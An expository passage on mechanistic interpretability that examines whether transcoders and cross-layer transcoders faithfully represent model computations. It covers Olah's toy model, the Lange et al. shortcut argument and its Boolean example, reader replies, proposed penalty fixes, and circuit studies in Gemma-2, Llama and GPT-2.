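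Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, and the graph for this problem has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 for the last digit while keeping the tens. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them changes.

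### A transcoder with no error and the wrong mechanism

A replacement can have zero reconstruction error on every training input and still work differently from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original layer lacks. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on ordinary data learns almost exactly these neurons.

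Olah then makes about 5 per cent of the training data identical copies of one point, whose first three coordinates are 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. The transcoder develops a feature that detects this point and outputs all three ones, because training favours sparse activity and one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. The original layer has no such mechanism and treats the point like any other.

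Suppose such a feature alone produces the output at this point, with activation x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2. At the repeated point its activation is 1 and the output is exactly right, so an error node there would be zero. If x_1 falls to 0.5, the correct values for the first three coordinates are 0.5, 1 and 1, but the feature writes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A graph for the repeated point would show each output depending on all three inputs, although it really depends on only one.

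Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original's slopes as well as its outputs. An extra training term penalizes the difference between their Jacobians, the tables of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In the toy model, this removed the false feature but slightly distorted some of the remaining ones. An exact match may be undesirable in a real model, because neurons that each serve several features also add small, irrelevant slopes. Olah presents the work as an informal note and asks readers to have low confidence in all of it.

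### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Olah points out that ordinary transcoders can diverge only so far from the original computation, because each one has to predict the result of a single step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge further, because a feature in an early layer can write the output of a later layer directly. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual training objective rewards such shortcuts.

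Their example is a network with known weights. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and also c differs from d:

```
layer 0:   e = ReLU(a − b − 1)     f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
           g = ReLU(c − d − 1)     h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
layer 1:   i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If a differs from b, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. So i is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d, and the network needs two steps to compute i.

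Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in layer 1. Eight features in layer 0 acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote the answer directly to layer 1. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their layer-1 features read e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does.

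Every error node in this CLT's graphs would be zero, so both graph scores would be 1. But suppose both pairs differ and we set e, f, g and h to zero after layer 0. The original model's answer changes from yes to no, while the CLT's graph gives no reason to expect a change, because the answer there doesn't depend on these values.

The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. Once an early feature is active, extending it to later layers therefore adds much less to the penalty than activating new features there.

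Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the influence in the CLT's graphs came from layers 0 and 1, but with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across all layers.

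This evidence is indirect because a CLT would also concentrate influence in early layers if it correctly merged a chain of repeated features into one, as intended. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma-2 2B also came from different developers. The JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base concentrated its features in the middle layers, so CLTs do not always concentrate features in the first layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained that CLT with a different sparsity penalty, which depends on the number of active features.

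In a case study of Gemma-2 2B, graphs from two kinds of transcoder suggest different mechanisms for the same prediction. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features that promote forms of "sell". The CLT's graph looks like a pure lookup from the words of the licence.

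The verb features respond to more than the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, but they acknowledge that without knowing the true mechanism, they can't rule out that the CLT's account is correct and the per-layer transcoders add spurious steps.

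### Replies to the criticism

Some readers questioned whether skipped steps matter if the outputs are right. One argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. The reply was that faithfulness requires more, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same product for all numbers. The reader's standard may be enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but the difference between the methods still matters to someone who wants to know what happens when an intermediate value changes.

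Another reader suggested that the licence example might show only that this particular CLT lacked a feature. Lange and colleagues meant the example to illustrate such a gap, because their argument predicts that CLTs will tend to lack features in middle layers. One example can't establish that tendency, but they say they are working on more.

The toy example may also make shortcuts look too easy. With two pairs of inputs, the lookup table needs only four features for the answer yes. If the task were to check whether the two inputs differ in every one of ten pairs, 2^10 = 1,024 inputs would give the answer yes, and the table would need a feature for each. The original method would need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues note that lookup tables may be infeasible for complex inputs.

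They think the most promising remedy is to apply a separate penalty to the length of what a feature writes to each layer and sum these penalties, which removes the √9 advantage. They had not tested it, but a reader who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. This informal result suggests that the form of the penalty is not the only cause, since a feature that is already active can still write to later layers without increasing the number of active features. Other proposals would let each feature write only to the next few layers, or reward agreement with the activity of the original neurons.

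Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible example in 18L. With per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen activate features for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT's graph is wrong about the mechanism, although it is much easier to read.

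### Circuits in open models

Several groups have since applied attribution graphs to openly available models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 2B activates features for Texas, then features for saying "Austin". According to Lindsey and colleagues, the graph also contains shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which supports the role shown for them in the graph.

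The comparison is less clear for addition. Earlier work found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, while attribution graphs for the same task show features that act as lookup tables for particular combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they can split a smooth structure into many separate features. The resulting graph may be accurate for 57 + 39 without showing the general rule for addition.

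A study of GPT-2 used CLTs to examine how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It found sensible features, such as one that suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems irrelevant to the task. The resulting explanation differed somewhat from an earlier analysis made without transcoders, mainly because many features responded only to a narrow range of years. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many other cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important parts of the circuit.

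*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, measures how few connections between features are enough to preserve the computation between two SAEs at different layers. SAEs trained separately for each layer can have features that affect many later features unnecessarily, which makes circuits larger. "Staircase" SAEs, which reuse features from earlier layers, needed fewer connections than ordinary SAEs in a toy model and in GPT-2 Small. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to read, but they don't show that the model uses that circuit. The CLT in the Boolean example, for instance, removed the connections that the original network's answer depended on.
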